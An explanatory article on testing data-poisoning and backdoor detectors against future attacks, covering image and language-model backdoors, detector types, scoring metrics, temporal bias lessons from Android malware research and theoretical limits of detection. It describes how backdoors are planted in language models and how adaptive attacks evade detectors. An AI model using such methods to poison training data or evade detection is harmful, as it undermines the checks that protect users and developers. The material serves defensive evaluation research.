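# Evaluating Data Poisoning Detectors Against Future Attacks

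## Data poisoning, backdoors and the detectors that look for them

Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. An attacker can hide the misbehaviour by planting a backdoor (also called a trojan), which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern or phrase. A detector flags poisoned training examples, backdoored models or triggered inputs. Researchers have published many detectors with excellent scores, but mostly on attacks that were already public when work on the detector began. A deployed detector also has to handle attacks that were not public then, and estimating how well it will do so requires a different kind of test.

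### Two backdoors

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor in a network that classifies US traffic signs. They took a set of 8,612 images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of some of the signs, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The network trained on this mixture classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without poison, so a customer testing it on ordinary held-out photographs would have noticed nothing. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

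Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor attack on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write). Models trained from scratch on data containing these documents wrote normally until the trigger appeared, and gibberish after it. The attack worked on every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100.

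The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added. Counted in tokens, the 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, yet poisoning them took no more documents, so a low poison rate does not indicate that a model is safe.

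The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works. For image classifiers, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, give a formal version:

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target label, given that y ≠ target label ]

Here x is a test image, y its true label, T the operation that adds the trigger, and f the trained model. The condition excludes images that already belong to the target class, because the model would assign them to that class without any trigger. The ASR can also be measured for text. In another experiment by Souly and colleagues, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and the ASR was the share of triggered outputs that switched.

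In a dirty-label attack such as the stop-sign attack, the attacker adds the trigger and also changes the label. The wrong labels can help a defender find the poisoned images. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 images in a training set of 50,000, then ran a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images over the whole set. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss, meaning those whose labels fitted the classifier's predictions worst. Some of the 20 were plainly mislabelled.

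In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image matches its label, so checking for wrong labels won't reveal the attack. But the attack is harder to carry out. If the attacker only adds a trigger to correctly labelled pictures of birds, the model can still classify them by the birds and need not learn the trigger. Even when Turner and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the images this way, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class. They solved this by slightly distorting the images before adding the trigger. A person could still see a bird, but the distortion made the images hard for a model to classify, so it relied on the trigger.

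### What detectors inspect

Some detectors inspect training examples. Activation Clustering, which *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) describes among the older methods, groups a network's internal responses to the images of one class. If the responses fall into two separate clusters, one probably holds real members of the class and the other holds images that are there because of a trigger. *GradSentry* (2026) checks the data used to fine-tune a language model. It computes each example's gradient, the adjustment to the model's weights that training on that example would make, and flags examples whose gradients are spread unusually evenly over many directions. These methods need the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model usually lacks.

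Other detectors inspect the finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, divides them into two approaches. Weight analysis searches the model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. A defender might compute summary statistics for a few hundred models known to be clean or backdoored, fit a simple classifier to them and apply it to a new model. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour. Neural Cleanse, an early example, takes each class in turn and searches for a small change that would push images of other classes into it. In a clean traffic-sign network, that should take a fairly large change for every class. If adding a small square is enough to make the network classify other signs as "speed limit",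 and no other class needs so small a change, the defender has probably found a backdoor and something close to its trigger. Weight analysis is fast but works less well on large models, while trigger inversion needs much more computation. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark for trigger recovery in language models that assumes the defender has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison.

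A third group of detectors inspects inputs at run time. STRIP blends an incoming image with several clean ones. Blending normally changes the classifier's predictions, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the same one, so unusually steady predictions suggest that the image contains a trigger. TRIM, from *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), paints over one region of the image at a time and reruns the classifier. If the prediction changes, TRIM flags the region as suspicious. It skips large regions because painting over the main object, such as a stop sign, would also change the prediction.

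Detecting a backdoor does not remove it. A defender who has flagged a model still has to decide whether to discard it or repair it, for example by pruning neurons that respond only to the trigger. TRIM does both detection and removal on inputs. It flags a region and then repaints it so that the classifier can classify the input correctly. Removal methods need their own measures, chiefly the ASR that remains afterwards and the accuracy the method preserves on clean inputs. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because traces of the backdoor may survive the repair.

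### Scoring a detector

Two rates describe a detector's decisions. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned items that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on a mixture of 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean training examples. An imaginary detector might divide that mixture as follows:

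| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 252 | 4,788 | 5,040 |

Its TPR is 80/100, or 80%, and its FPR is 252/5,040, or 5%. The real filters did far worse, and most configurations found none of the 100 poisoned examples. The study set its anomaly filters to flag 2% of the examples. At that setting, a filter that flags only clean examples has a TPR of zero and an FPR of about 2%, yet it classifies roughly 96% of the mixture correctly, so plain accuracy is a poor measure of a poisoning detector.

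An attack can succeed even against a detector with a very high TPR. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a training-data filter that catches 99.9% of poison. If an attack needs about 287,000 poisoned tokens, the attacker can submit a thousand times as many, about 287 million, and expect enough to get through. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, that is only 0.00029% of the data.

TPR and FPR both depend on the alarm threshold the defender sets. ROC-AUC summarises performance across all thresholds in one number between 0 and 1. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned item a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to give poisoned items lower scores than clean ones.

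That last case occurred in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which hid poison in the sort of training data developers use to raise their benchmark scores and tried an existing filter that treats high loss as suspicious. Roughly the same clue exposed dirty-label images in the experiment by Turner and colleagues, but here the loss came from a model already fine-tuned on the poison. The model had learned the poisoned examples better than the clean ones, so their loss was lower, and the filter's ROC-AUC on the three tasks was 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000. Reversing the ranking would make it almost perfect, but only a defender who had already seen the attack would know to do that.

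### Known-attack holdouts and future attacks

Suppose a team uses ten attacks to build a detector of triggered inputs. All ten stamp a small patch on the image, and they differ in the patch's colour, size and position. Attacks like these, which make their poison or triggers in the same way and differ only in settings, form an attack family. The team develops the detector on some of the images and sets the rest aside as a known-attack holdout, which is a test set of fresh examples from attack families that were available when the team built the detector. The detector catches 98% of the triggered images in the holdout. Some months later, an attacker plants a backdoor whose trigger slightly bends the whole image instead of adding a patch.

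The 98% is a sound estimate of how the detector will do on more images from those ten attacks, but it doesn't apply to the bent pictures, because the holdout contained no new kind of trigger. Testing a million more patched images would only make the 98% more precise. The detector may have learned some general sign of tampering, or it may respond to small high-contrast squares, and its score on patched images would be the same either way.

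Measurements of the traces that attacks leave suggest that detectors that work on known attacks could miss new ones in practice. Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks by their traces in the image, in the model's internal features and in its weights. Patch attacks tend to leave strong traces in features and weights. Warping attacks barely alter the image, and their traces inside the model vary. Clean-label attacks leave little trace in the weights but alter the image more. Within a dataset, the average rank correlation between traces in the image and traces in the weights was −0.28, so attacks that leave a weaker trace in one tend slightly to leave a stronger trace in the other. The team also ran ten defences and found that a small trace was associated with evasion mainly when the defence relied on that type of trace. A detector that relies on a trace shared by many patch attacks could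 therefore do well on all of them and still miss a new attack that doesn't leave that trace.

Run-time defences that work well against patch attacks sometimes fail against label-consistent attacks, the clean-label kind that Turner and colleagues introduced. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an older method called ZIP that cleans up inputs cut the ASR of a patch attack from 97.17% to 5.56%, but the ASR of a label-consistent attack was still 88.20%. The exact figures deserve some caution because ZIP was a competitor to the method that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy were proposing. ShrinkPad, which shrinks each image and pads the border, left an ASR between 7% and 11% on all five CIFAR-10 attacks. On the larger photographs of ImageNet-10, however, it left 8.43% for the patch attack and 77.78% for the label-consistent one.

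Much of the published evidence comes from detectors built for patch triggers and tested on patch triggers. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Most tested their defence on one to five attacks, usually dirty-label ones with visible triggers, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021.

Testing whether a detector can catch future attacks requires a cutoff date, the day on which the builders freeze the detector's design, settings and threshold. A future attack is one first made public after that day. Malware researchers started insisting on such dates after finding temporal bias (scores inflated by information from after the test period began) in their own results. They also found spatial bias, where the test's mix of malicious and clean items differs from the mix in real use.

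A future attack may escape a detector simply because it is different from earlier attacks. WaNet, a warping attack, was designed to go unnoticed by people and input checks. If it also evades a detector that inspects the model's weights, it does so by luck. An adaptive attack, by contrast, is designed with knowledge of a particular detector in order to defeat it. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend come close to this. Methods such as Activation Clustering depend on triggered and clean images forming separate groups inside the model, so these attacks deliberately weaken the link between trigger and target class until the groups overlap.

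Evading detection this way can weaken the backdoor. When Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of the training data with Adap-Patch, the backdoor worked on 92.2% of triggered CIFAR-10 images but on fewer than 3% in each of three other datasets. A backdoor that rarely works is easy to miss and does little harm, so a missed attack is little evidence of a detector's weakness until the tester has checked the attack's ASR.

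Whether an attack counts as adaptive depends on the detector under test. Adap-Patch was designed to beat clustering methods, so it is just another unfamiliar attack when tested on a weight-analysis detector. A large collection of later attacks can therefore show how a detector handles unfamiliar attacks without including any designed to beat it. Someone has to design such an attack, but Abad and colleagues report that an adaptive attacker had been considered for only about 58% of the defences they surveyed.

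## How malware researchers found that their test scores were inflated

By 2018, published machine-learning classifiers for detecting malicious Android apps had scored as high as 0.99 out of 1. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested three of them on apps dated after the training data ended. The best averaged 0.64 over two years and the worst 0.32. Much of the gap arose because researchers had mixed old and new apps before dividing them into training and test sets, and some had tested on a far higher proportion of malware than a real app store contains.

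### The apps, the classifiers and the F1 score

The team sampled 129,728 apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016 from AndroZoo, a public archive that collects Android apps from Google Play and other stores and records a date for each. It labeled them with results from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs. An app counted as malware if at least four programs flagged it and as clean if none did, and the team left out apps flagged by one to three. That gave 12,735 malicious apps and 116,993 clean ones. The team chose a malware share of about 10% because estimates for Android apps in general ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and 10% was a rough average.

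Drebin, the first classifier, records features of an app's code without running it, such as the permissions the app requests and the web addresses it contains. It then uses a linear model to separate malicious apps from clean ones. MaMaDroid models which functions in the app call which others and passes the resulting probabilities to a random forest (a large collection of decision trees). The third classifier, which later papers call DeepDrebin, is a deep neural network that uses Drebin's features.

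All the scores are F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malicious, with recall, which is another name for the true positive rate:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

TP is the number of malicious apps flagged, FP the number of clean apps flagged, and FN the number of malicious apps missed. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Suppose a classifier flags 80 of 100 malicious apps and 252 of 5,040 clean ones. Its recall is 0.80, but its precision is 80/332, or 0.24, so its F1 is 0.37.

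### What random splits leak

Malware studies commonly used ten-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles the collection, divides it into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Drebin's F1 on the team's apps was 0.91 under this procedure, and MaMaDroid's was 0.83. The team then trained both on apps from 2014 and tested them, without retraining, on apps from 2015 and 2016. Drebin's F1 fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32.

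Most malware belongs to a family of closely related programs, and random splits scatter each family across the training and test sets. If a collection holds five variants of one program and one of them lands in the test set, the chance that the other four land there too is about one in 10,000, so the classifier has almost certainly trained on a near-copy of the app it is tested on. In real use, when a new family appears, the training data contains no programs related to it. Near-copies that leak from the test period into the training data are the main source of temporal bias.

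Malware families change over time, so classifiers can misclassify new samples from old families as well as samples from new ones. *AndroTruth* (2025) tested two classifiers that identify an app's malware family, using only families with samples on both sides of the time split. Both did substantially worse on the later samples than in a random five-fold test. Researchers call such changes in the data "concept drift".

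Pendlebury and colleagues tried four ways of splitting the apps by time and varied the share of malware. The table gives F1 scores when the training and test sets were both 10% malware and when both were 90%.

| Split | Drebin, 10% | MaMaDroid, 10% | Drebin, 90% | MaMaDroid, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (ten-fold) | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Testing on apps from the past | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
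| Malicious and clean apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Training on the past, testing on the future | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

When 10% of the test apps were malware, the realistic split in the last row gave both classifiers their lowest scores. When 90% were malware, the same split gave 0.94 and 0.96, and the decline over time almost disappeared. But a program that flagged every app would have done about as well, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.9, for an F1 of 0.95.

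This second distortion, called spatial bias, comes from the unrealistic share of malware and inflates precision. The classifier that flagged 80 of 100 malicious apps and 252 of 5,040 clean ones had a precision of 0.24 and an F1 of 0.37. If the test included only 100 clean apps, the same classifier would raise five false alarms at the same false positive rate, so its precision would rise to 0.94 and its F1 to 0.86. MaMaDroid's published F1 of 0.99 came from a collection in which 86% of the apps were malware.

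### Three constraints on a fair test

To remove both biases, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three constraints. Earlier malware researchers had already suggested the first, and the other two were new.

1. Every training item predates every test item. In symbols, time(s<sub>i</sub>) < time(s<sub>j</sub>) for every s<sub>i</sub> in the training set and every s<sub>j</sub> in the test set.
2. Malicious and clean items in each test period come from the same stretch of time. If the period starts at t and lasts Δ, then t ≤ time(s) < t + Δ for every item s in it, malicious or clean.
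3. The test set has a realistic class ratio. In symbols, δ ≈ σ̂, where δ is the share of malware in the test set and σ̂ is the estimated share in actual use.

The second constraint prevents a classifier from scoring well just by detecting an app's age. Android's programming interfaces change from version to version, so if the malware in a test dates from 2014 and the clean apps from 2016, a classifier can tell them apart by recognising functions that didn't exist in 2014, without learning anything about malicious behaviour. The experiment in the third row of the table violates this constraint, and its scores at 10% malware are well above those in the last row.

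The third constraint applies only to the test set. Developers may train on whatever share of malware works best, provided they choose it without looking at the test data. When the team raised the malware share in MaMaDroid's training set from 10% to 50%, the classifier missed 2,689 malicious apps over the two test years, down from 5,689. False alarms rose from 274 to 4,160, but average F1 still improved from 0.32 to 0.53.

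### Averaging over time

A single score for a two-year test hides whether the classifier failed at once or slowly. The team therefore computed F1 separately for each month and summarised the months with a measure it called Area Under Time (AUT):

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(x<sub>k</sub>) + f(x<sub>k+1</sub>)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Here f is the performance measure, usually F1, N is the number of test periods and f(x<sub>k</sub>) is the score in period k. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results, which is the trapezoidal rule for the area under a curve. Suppose a classifier scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30 in four successive periods. The neighbouring averages are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.45, and

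AUT = (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.67

The plain mean of the four scores is 0.65. The AUT differs slightly because it gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others.

Over the 24 test months, the deep network had an AUT of 0.64, Drebin 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. MaMaDroid came last even though it had the highest published score. Cross-validation with a realistic class ratio would have given Drebin and the deep network about the same score. The biases inflated some scores far more than others, so subtracting a fixed amount from every published result would not have recovered the true order.

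The new ranking did not fully hold up either. In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested Drebin and DeepDrebin over four years, using 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. The detectors had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84 in cross-validation, but their AUT over the 48 test months was 0.50 and 0.49. DeepDrebin was again ahead over the first two years, but not over all four. It led only in the second year, by 0.55 to 0.51.

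AUT alone cannot show this kind of reversal. If the four scores in the example above came in reverse order, rising from 0.30 to 0.90, AUT would still be 0.67. Kan and colleagues recommend also reporting AUT over shorter windows, such as three months or a year.

They also tested classifiers outside Android and found much less decay. A classifier of Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files had 0.97. But the PDF test lasted only ten weeks, and the Windows data counted a file as malware only if at least 40 antivirus programs flagged it, which probably left out the harder cases. The drop in the Android tests won't necessarily be the same size in other fields.

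### How common the mistakes were

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. The papers covered subjects including malware, network intrusions and website fingerprinting. Two reviewers read each paper, and the team resolved doubtful cases in the paper's favour. Every paper had at least three of the ten mistakes.

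The most common mistake was sampling bias, where the data do not represent the real population. It affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, the use of information that a developer would not have in practice, affected 73%. This category includes temporal bias but also other mistakes, such as tuning a system on its test set or removing outliers with statistics computed from the whole collection, so 73% is not the share of papers that mixed past and future. More than half of the papers also had an inappropriate threat model, an unsuitable performance measure or a test confined to the laboratory. The team contacted 135 of the papers' authors. All 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might suffer from at least one of the mistakes.

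An experiment by Arp and colleagues exposed a shortcut that a time split would not remove. They combined 10,000 clean apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores, then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious ones from Google Play. The recall of the detector Drebin fell from 0.964 to 0.846. The address play.google.com was among the five features it relied on most to recognise clean apps, so Drebin had partly learned to tell one store from another. Its accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, so a researcher who reported accuracy alone might have missed the problem.

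### Two datasets that follow the rules and disagree

Malware researchers still use the three constraints. *DRMD* (2025), which trains a malware detector by reinforcement learning, treats them as requirements for a valid test and reports AUT. But in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two well-known Android datasets and found that following the constraints does not guarantee a stable answer.

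The APIGraph and Transcendent datasets both satisfy all three constraints, and the team compared them over the same years, 2014 to 2018. All five classifiers did better on APIGraph. When the team trained on one year and tested on the next, Drebin's AUT averaged 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent. HCC, a newer classifier and the best of the five, averaged 0.91 and 0.72. In Transcendent, new malware families steadily replaced the ones in the 2014 training data, while APIGraph had no clear trend. The team identified five choices that could lead to such differences.

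An app can be dated by when its developer last modified the code (its creation date), when a store published it, or when an archive or VirusTotal first received it. *TESSERACT* used creation dates. Its researchers had checked the dates of about 25,000 apps against VirusTotal's records and found that they matched. Chow and colleagues object that attackers can easily alter a creation date and that Android development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. Old malware also keeps circulating, so an app created in 2014 may not reach an archive until years later.

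To measure the effect, the researchers rebuilt the Transcendent dataset six times, three times from the apps AndroZoo held when the dataset was first collected and three times from those it held in 2025. All six versions covered the same range of creation dates and had the same number of malicious apps per month. In the 2025 versions, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in the training year. Two researchers could therefore study the same years by the same rules and get different tests because one collected the apps later. Sorting apps by creation date can also violate the first constraint unnoticed. An app written in 2014 but unknown to defenders until 2017 goes into the 2014 training set, although no real classifier could have learned from it then.

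The date VirusTotal first received an app is a poor substitute for the app's publication date. The team compared the two for Google Play apps published from 2021 to 2023. For malware from 2023, VirusTotal's dates lined up with the publication dates no better than random dates did, even after the team allowed for delays. The team recommends using the store's own publication date when a test is meant to represent that store.

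**Lucky splits.** A classifier may do well because its training year happened to be unusually informative, or because the malware of the following year happened to change little. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. They trained each classifier on one year of Transcendent and tested it on the next. The results for four of the five were as follows, with MalScan and RAMDA being two further published classifiers:

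| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin | MalScan | RAMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 2017 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 2018 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Mean AUT | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

A researcher who had tested only on 2018 would have ranked MalScan above Drebin. Drebin scored higher in each of the other three years, twice by more than 0.25. All four tests satisfied the first constraint, so that constraint does not prevent a researcher from picking a year that happens to favor one detector.

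The last two rows are the remedy that the team proposes, the averaged AUT or A-AUT:

A-AUT = (μ, σ), the mean and standard deviation of AUT(C trained on T<sub>i</sub>, tested on E<sub>i</sub>) over all i

C is the classifier, T<sub>i</sub> is the i-th training window and E<sub>i</sub> is the test window that follows it. Six years of data and one-year windows give five pairs. For Drebin, the mean of the four scores in the table is (0.71 + 0.75 + 0.63 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.72. The standard deviation of 0.06 indicates how much the score varies by year, but it is a rough estimate because there are only four splits. The gap of 0.02 between Drebin and DeepDrebin is too small to show which is better. The gap between Drebin and MalScan is large on average, and only one year contradicts it.

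Nearly all of APIGraph's clean apps had appeared on Google Play, but only about 10% of its malware had. Most of the malware came from VirusShare, a malware repository. A detector could therefore use an app's source as a shortcut, the same one Arp and colleagues had found. Chow and colleagues tested an extreme version of this. They trained Drebin on clean apps from Google Play and malware from other sources, and it scored an F1 of 0.899 on a test set built the same way. When they swapped the sources in the test set, the score fell to 0.082, below the 0.18 that flagging every app would have scored.

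Mixing sources evenly does not solve the problem, because apps differ from store to store. When trained only on Google Play apps, Drebin scored 0.776 on other Google Play apps but 0.265 on apps from the other sources. The team recommends drawing malicious and clean apps from the same stores and reporting a separate score for each store. These experiments used random samples with no time split, so they isolate the effect of the store but don't show how it would combine with decay over time.

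Transcendent counts an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flag it, and APIGraph requires at least fifteen. Stricter thresholds leave out malware that is harder to recognise. Even a threshold of four discards more than 56% of the AndroZoo apps that at least one program flagged. When the team rebuilt APIGraph with lower thresholds, HCC's AUT fell from 0.84 to 0.83 with a threshold of four and to 0.77 with a threshold of two. On Transcendent, changing the threshold made no statistically clear difference. The threshold alone therefore probably explains little of the gap between the two datasets, and the separation of stores in APIGraph seems a more likely cause. The team recommends a threshold of two, the lowest at which labels are reasonably stable.

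Neither dataset came with a reason for its size. A purely statistical method for choosing a representative sample of Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023 selected 26,741 clean apps and only 206 malicious ones, too few to train a useful classifier. The team instead calculated the minimum malware sample separately, at 19,645 apps, and added nine times as many clean apps. Drebin's mean AUT on this dataset was 0.43. With the same amount of malware but only 26,946 clean apps, it was 0.59, another example of spatial bias.

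Chow and colleagues then reviewed 527 papers on Android malware detection and found 42 datasets. Forty of the 42, or 95%, broke three or more of their five recommendations. The creators of 33 datasets ignored the type of timestamp when sampling, and the creators of only seven tested on more than one time split. Some breaches are minor, such as using a threshold of four antivirus programs, and most of the datasets are older than the recommendations. The other two datasets, Transcendent and the one from *TESSERACT*, met three of the five. Fabio Pierazzi and Lorenzo Cavallaro worked on both and also co-wrote the survey.

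## Stating what the detector is claimed to catch

"Detects unknown backdoors" is not a claim that anyone can test, because it leaves open what would count as a failure. A testable claim settles five things before the test begins:

1. What the detector inspects: training examples, a finished model, or inputs and outputs at run time.
2. What the defender has access to, such as the model's weights, its training data, some clean examples or a clean model for comparison.
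3. What the attacker controls and knows. One attacker may control a few web pages that end up in the training data, and another the whole training process. Either may know nothing about the detector or have a copy of it.
4. The TPR and FPR that the builders promise at a fixed threshold.
5. How long the promise lasts. As with the Android malware classifiers, a rate measured at the cutoff date may not hold a year later.

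Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that almost all defence papers test only on backdoored models and do not report the false positive rate, which is how often the method flags clean models.

### Five meanings of "unseen"

Papers use "unseen" and "unknown" for attacks of very different novelty. Take a detector of triggered images whose builders worked with small-patch attacks:

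| Meaning of "unseen" | Example |
|---|---|
| A new instance of a known attack | New photographs with a patch the builders used |
| A new trigger of a known type | A patch of a different colour, size or position |
| A new family | A warping attack that was already public but that the builders left out |
| A family published after the cutoff date | An attack nobody had published when the builders froze the detector |
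| An adaptive attack | An attack whose designer studied this detector in order to defeat it |

Holding out a published attack family is a weaker test than waiting for a later one, because the detector's builders had probably read about the published attack, and that may have influenced their design even if they never trained on it. An adaptive attack need not belong to a new family. For example, an attacker who knows that a detector ignores very small patches can shrink the patch. A detector could therefore catch several later families and still miss an adapted version of an old one.

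Sometimes "unseen" refers to the model rather than the attack. *ArcGen* (2025), which presents a detector of backdoored models, uses the word for network architectures that were absent from the detector's training. Earlier detectors did well against the BadNets attack on architectures they had trained on and much worse on others. Testing on new architectures is useful, but it doesn't show whether a detector catches new attacks.

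### Three recent detectors and the attacks they faced

Three detectors from 2025 and 2026 for language models require no prior knowledge of the trigger. This is an advantage, but it does not mean they have caught a new kind of attack.

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi et al., 2026) calls a backdoor unknown if the defender has neither the trigger nor the output it produces. Its detector inspects models and relies on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The defender starts training the suspect model and a clean baseline on an invented trigger, and flags the suspect if its initial loss is lower than the baseline's by more than a set amount. In a one-billion-parameter model, the gap was about the same with one planted backdoor as with nine.

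The planted backdoors and the new trigger came from the same collection, so the test covered only new triggers of a known type. The suspect model had already trained on similar examples, which might explain part of its lower loss. For detection, the team reported loss curves but no TPR or FPR. Its wider tests, which used typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns as triggers, measured how well the method removes backdoors. The detector also needs a clean baseline model, although the team criticises earlier defences for depending on one.

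*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) inspects a model's output as it is generated and flags a response if the model gives more than ten tokens in a row a probability above 0.99. The method assumes that the attacker has trained the model to produce one fixed sentence. With 10,000 training examples, a poison rate of 10% and three passes through the data, the model trains on that sentence 3,000 times but on each clean example only three times, so it produces the sentence with unusually high confidence.

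On a Llama model, ConfGuard's average true positive rate was between 97.0% and 99.4% on three datasets, and its average false positive rate was between 1.7% and 7.8%. In the worst combination of model, dataset and attack, the false positive rate was 60%. The five attacks used rare words, a sentence structure and three writing styles as triggers, and all of these methods were published between 2017 and 2021. Wang and colleagues also studied the effect of their thresholds on the same datasets, so this was a test on known attacks. They tried two more target sentences, which is some evidence about new outputs.

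In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary prompt and feed each of the model's replies back to it as the next prompt, up to ten times. They expect the text to drift towards the data used for fine-tuning and eventually set off the backdoor. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but has to recognise the malicious output.

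The method found backdoors in five of six backdoored models. It also flagged one of six clean models, where one chain had produced an ordinary remark about surveillance cameras. The backdoors covered eleven categories of misbehaviour, but Hasan and Hossain planted them all the same way, with backdoor examples making up 80% of the fine-tuning data. Drift towards the poison is much more likely at that rate than at the very low rates that Souly and colleagues tested.

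None of the three tests included an adaptive attack or an attack family published after the detector was built. ConfGuard and Hasan and Hossain's method also depend on what the backdoor makes the model write, as does an earlier detector, ICLScan. Hasan and Hossain report that ICLScan's scores were nearly perfect but the defender must already know the type of output. Souly and colleagues' English-to-German backdoor produces no fixed sentence for ConfGuard to detect, and a German reply need not look malicious.

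### Why no detector can catch everything

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that every detector of poisoned training examples needs such a restriction. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and kept the correct labels. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. An attacker may not have to alter the training data, since adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball".

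Suppose a training set contains many images of cats in hats. An attacker may have put them there, or some owners may like dressing up their cats. If the images are the same in both cases, a detector that uses only the images must give the same result in both, and one result will be wrong. The defender can do better only by knowing something about clean data, for example that cats rarely wear hats. The argument assumes the defender has no such knowledge.

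Pichler and colleagues reach a negative result about detection even when the defender knows the exact distribution of clean data, P₀. They treat a training set as N independent draws. Every example in a clean set comes from P₀, while each example in a poisoned set has a fixed chance of coming from the attacker's distribution P<sub>b</sub> instead. The defender receives one set or the other with equal probability, so guessing gives an error of 0.5. The defender sees the whole set but doesn't know P<sub>b</sub>.

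To keep the problem from being trivially impossible, the team requires the two distributions to be far apart. Their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, must be at least 1 − β, where β is small. The proof then has four steps:

1. Suppose there are K possible training examples and P₀ makes them all equally likely.
2. The attacker draws up a secret list of M examples at random, with M no larger than βK, and takes all the poison from it. The list covers so few of the possibilities that P<sub>b</sub> is far enough from P₀.
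3. To a detector without the list, each poisoned example looks like a random draw from all K. Only repeated use of the same entries can give the attack away.
4. If N is small compared with √M, repeats are unlikely, and without them the poisoned set has the same distribution as a clean one.

No detector can do well against every possible list, and for at least one of them

error ≥ ½ × exp(−N² / (M − N))

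With a list of one million examples and a training set of 100, the error is at least 0.495. With a training set of 1,000, the bound drops to 0.18 because repeats become common. If the number of possible examples is unlimited, the attacker can make the list as long as necessary, and the bound approaches 0.5. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, with β = 0.001, reducing the error to 10% would take at least 10<sup>3697</sup> training examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

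That number does not predict results for real photographs, because the proof uses a clean distribution in which every pattern of pixels is equally likely, and most such patterns look like static. The proof also counts any replacement of training data as a backdoor, whether or not the model misbehaves afterwards. Pichler and colleagues constructed a small example in which the attack changed a classifier's decisions and passed the detector's statistical test, but the attacker knew which statistic the detector used. They accept that detectors can work against particular attacks, but their result rules out a detector that works with no assumption about the attacker or the data.

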